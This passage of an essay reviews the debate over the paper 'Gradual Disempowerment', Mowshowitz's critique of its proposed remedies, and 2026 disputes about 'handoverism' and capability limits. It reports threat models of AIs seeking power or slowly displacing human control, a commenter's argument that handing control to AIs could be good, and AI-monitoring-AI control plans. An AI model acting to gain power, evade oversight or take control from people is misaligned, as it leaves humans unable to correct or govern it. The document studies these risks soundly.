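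Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. A defender of the paper then pointed out that someone who loses his savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems the best reason to doubt that ownership would protect ordinary people, because in a world without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position. But it doesn't refute Davidson, because if a government or a few rich people took everyone else's property, and their AIs obeyed them, the result would be the concentration of power that he predicts.

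The defender also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that this restriction would hold back AIs at least as much as people and would favour the few humans allowed to invest, a point that also supports Davidson.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean, roughly, that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. On that definition, he denies that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need misalignment or end in concentrated power. If "aligned" means that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that they do. Davidson found the distinction useful but still disagreed. Even with AIs aligned only in the weaker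 sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AIs that seek power.

They also disagree about whom the AIs would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, rather than the person at the top, who would end up rubber-stamping decisions. His example of formal power becoming ceremonial is Britain, where officials still do many things in the king's name. The British tax office descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century, when the king could spend the revenue, but he now has little say in it. If the AIs served a president personally instead, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

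Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AIs' goals. Another commenter pointed out that kings are an awkward precedent because they did foresee it and fought. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to monarchs who refused. This history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

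One of the paper's authors suggested that rulers might give up power knowingly. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and influence, after which his AI would do as it pleased with his domain. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought this involved misalignment, since the ruler could have handed over power to an AI that represented his interests. The author said it didn't, because the ruler had made a trade-off. They mostly disagree about what "misalignment" means, since the AI does what the ruler agreed to but doesn't serve his long-term interests.

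The author's deeper worry was that aligned AI would perform worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Davidson had reached a similar scenario when he tried to make the best case for the paper. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. To compete, people have to use AIs that don't seek power but divert more than 99% of what they produce to worthless ends, and a culture develops that excuses this. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change unlikely.

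## Why he found the proposed remedies insufficient

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and instead list partial measures and research directions. Mowshowitz goes through the list quickly, supporting some items but doubting that any would be enough. Most of his objections are about enforcement, since a rule that makes AI less useful gives people a reason to break it.

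### Measurement and taxes

The first remedies proposed in "Gradual Disempowerment" are ways to measure the problem. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AIs spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring AI's influence on culture by the proportion of popular content it creates, and its influence on politics by the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Mowshowitz asks what anybody would do if these measures revealed a problem.

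"Gradual Disempowerment" leaves open where the tipping points lie, so nobody knows which measurements should cause alarm. But measurement may be worth more than Mowshowitz allows. He fears that humanity's remaining ways out demand more than people are willing to do, and a visible decline might make them willing to do more.

One of these measures, labour's share of GDP, already has a long published history. In the series that Kulveit and colleagues use, from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis, the American share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. It would be a poor warning of disempowerment, because the share could fall while people kept control as owners, or hold steady while companies paid people to approve decisions they didn't understand.

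Mowshowitz is more favourable to a progressive tax on AI revenue, which would give people an income and subsidise human participation in important sectors. He notes that governments now do the opposite by taxing work heavily, and he would eventually abolish income tax on most or all human labour. But he doubts anyone could tell which income comes from AI once people do most of their work under an AI's direction.

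Mowshowitz thinks governments should try taxing AI revenue, but he has two doubts about it. The first is that owners could relabel the revenue as wages. If a government took 40% of AI revenue and nothing from wages, an owner whose AIs earned $1 million would owe $400,000, but only $200,000 if she called half of it her salary for supervising them. This problem looks solvable, because taxing all high incomes alike, whatever their source, would remove the reason to relabel them. His second doubt, about who would keep the tax in place, is harder to answer because the tax would benefit people whose work the state no longer needed.

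### Oversight, ownership and norms

Another proposal is to require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AIs may own. Mowshowitz expects such laws to be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from countries that don't have them. He asks whether anyone would force every nation to adopt them, and whether governments would have to ban cryptocurrency to stop AIs from holding money online.

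He also expects many people to act as front men for AIs that can't legally own anything. He may underrate how easily a front man could keep the money, since he would be the legal owner and the AI couldn't sue him. But the AI could give him a reason to cooperate by paying him a little every month.

Human overseers are a bigger weakness. Someone whose job is to approve an AI's decisions may know that he can't judge them and that he is the slowest part of the process. If he argues, his employer will probably replace him. Protection from dismissal, which many judges have, would let him argue safely but wouldn't help him understand what he was approving. Mowshowitz adds that all of this assumes there is no true superintelligence and that governments can still try to enforce their rules.

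Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this. They expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. They still think stopgaps could lead to something more robust. Mowshowitz says little about the value of buying time, which is odd because his own fallback plan depends on having some.

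He thinks cultural norms against overly autonomous AI would restrain only humans, and only if people could identify violators and punish them in ways that mattered. This seems to work in chess, where tournaments ban computer help and punish cheats, and spectators still want to watch people play even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. It would probably be harder in work like processing insurance claims, where few customers care that much whether a person did it.

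The remaining proposals would strengthen human influence directly. They include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and markets for betting on what a policy would do if adopted. Mowshowitz finds many of these too vague. He expects people to try versions of them anyway, and thinks the situation would be even more hopeless if they didn't. He doesn't separately rebut the proposal for AI delegates, but even loyal delegates might fail to solve collective action problems.

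More democracy might not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change, because it would act faster on whatever people had come to believe. They want research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a civilisation of people and AIs serving human values, but admit they have no compelling picture of success. Mowshowitz doesn't have one either. He is sure only that the present social contract won't survive superintelligence, and that giving everyone the most capable models with no rules at all would go badly.

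### Stopping deployment and stopping development

Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who doubts the world can agree to pause AI development should doubt even more that it can stop people from using AI once it exists. Nations, firms and individuals are all competing, and they will want whatever works better. Preventing them from using AI would take far more intrusive and widespread restrictions than preventing its development would.

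The way AI is supplied supports his view. The LessWrong post *ai is not inevitable* argues that scaling up AI takes unprecedented investment, government support and concentrated supply chains, so governments could reduce the computing power available for it and verify that others had done the same. Inspectors could monitor a small number of chip factories and data centres much more easily than every office where people might use a chatbot.

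But governments could restrict AI deployment one sector at a time. They already decide who may prescribe drugs, fly airliners or argue in court, and the people in those professions have good reasons to defend the rules. People could also keep their leverage without keeping every job. A country with human judges, legislators and police commanders would retain much of the influence that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes people losing. The economic cost would probably be modest, because a country's courts face far less foreign competition than its car factories do.

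Keeping people in command is much harder for armies, since a country that lost a war by doing so might also lose its independence. The comparison is therefore strongest for armies and export industries and weaker for courts and public offices, though even a judge could quietly ask an AI for the verdict and sign it.

Restrictions on development are also harder to repair after a failure than sectoral rules are. A legislature can tighten a failed rule on AI in hospitals, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Mowshowitz would reply that displacement escalates quickly once it begins, so there may be little time to correct a failed rule.

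### Asking an aligned AI for the answer

Mowshowitz half endorses the fallback of building superintelligence in a controlled way, aligning it and then asking it how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He considers this much safer than asking AI to solve alignment, because the AI giving the advice would already be aligned and therefore trustworthy. Asking AI to solve alignment gives one of the trickiest problems to a system nobody yet has good reason to trust, though he expects the major developers to do it anyway because they are racing. He says the fallback "could work" but doesn't want it to be the main plan.

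He worries most that people will take irreversible steps before they can ask for advice. Some solutions may need years of preparation, and making very capable AI generally available could rule out others. By then, an adviser might give a correct answer that people needed three years earlier.

Another difficulty follows from his own definition of alignment. An AI aligned with the company that built it will presumably look for an answer that suits the company. Rival states would also have to agree to any answer that requires them to give something up. A brilliant adviser could design a better treaty and perhaps persuade people to sign it, but a superintelligence that persuades everyone to accept its plan is already steering events. People would need to be able to refuse the plan, and to understand it well enough for refusal to be a real choice.

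### Giving up control on purpose

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Duvenaud, the commenter pointed to the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution, but added that most other people had gained. AIs might also be capable of welfare, in which case their interests would count. The commenter thought that whether a mind is sentient matters far more than whether it is made of brain tissue or silicon, and compared AIs to children, whom most people are happy to see grow up and pursue their own goals.

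On this view, people would live on property protected by law, much as retirees do now. The commenter, like Cowen, noted that individuals already live safely among others who could overpower them. Others asked what people could offer in trade, and whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. One also asked whether AIs would earn higher returns on their capital and eventually own nearly all of it.

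Mowshowitz has not seen a proposal for deliberately handing control to AIs that has much chance of avoiding human extinction, or that he expects to preserve much of value in the universe. He asks people who favour handing over control to say so openly. His reply is mostly a prediction and the commenter's argument is mostly moral, so someone could accept both. Disempowerment might be fine if it were peaceful and lawful and the AIs were sentient, but it could still be a terrible goal if those conditions were unlikely to hold.

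The condition about sentience matters because an impartial observer would have no reason to celebrate the AIs' success if they felt nothing. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it.

### Handoverism

By late 2026 this had become a public argument about what AI companies intended. Critics used "handoverism" for the view that people should plan to let AIs take charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described one anonymous employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and feared that everyone would otherwise die. Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco.

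In February 2025, Mowshowitz called not building superintelligence the obvious suggestion, but he set it aside because it did not seem to be "on the table". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He wrote that not building superintelligence was the only plan he knew of that avoided handover and wasn't at least as doomed. He had become more critical of the alternatives, but he didn't claim that restraint had become easy.

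Mowshowitz discussed at some length an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who suggested using AI to monitor and control other AIs while aligned systems stayed far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz praised the post but noted that the plan required a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak did not know how to set or enforce. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and had observed that organisations tend to end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. This is only an insider's impression, but it fits the seventh premise well.

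Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected handing human control over to AI on 25 November 2026. The news site Axios had reported a common view inside his company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug.

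Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams did not accept the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). Williams thought that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Garrison Lovely argued in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that replacing people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because nobody voted for it.

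Lovely's complaint is closer to the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, people can lose influence to AIs that complete one whole task after another, without anyone deciding that AI should govern. Amodei did say that deployment may need to slow or stop if it threatens severe job disruption, or if AI helps to develop its successors without adequate supervision. The second condition was already pressing, as Anthropic said that its Claude model had written over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

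### Whether restraint had become available

In September, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, though not stop, so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying it would hand China an advantage.

OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. That last point is very close to the one Mowshowitz was trying to make with his "Phase 2".

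Setting a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it had narrowed the next piece of text down to four equally likely options. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and zero for perfect prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one such measure and thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures when doing so was somewhat against its own interest.

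Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, doesn't affect it. A cap on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

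Data from models with downloadable weights suggest that a cap would miss much of the progress in AI capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that these models' scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At the central estimate, four years under a cap would bring roughly as much progress as two years without one. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap led them to work harder on everything it didn't cover.

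Restraint was easier to discuss in December 2026 than in February 2025. Two leading rivals had published figures that each would normally have kept secret, and one had said it would rather forgo superintelligence than lose control. But they had not agreed on a number or on who would enforce it. The proposed limits, which could also loosen over time, govern how far AI may exceed human ability. An AI held only slightly above that level could still take over most human work, so even a successful agreement might leave much of gradual disempowerment unaddressed.
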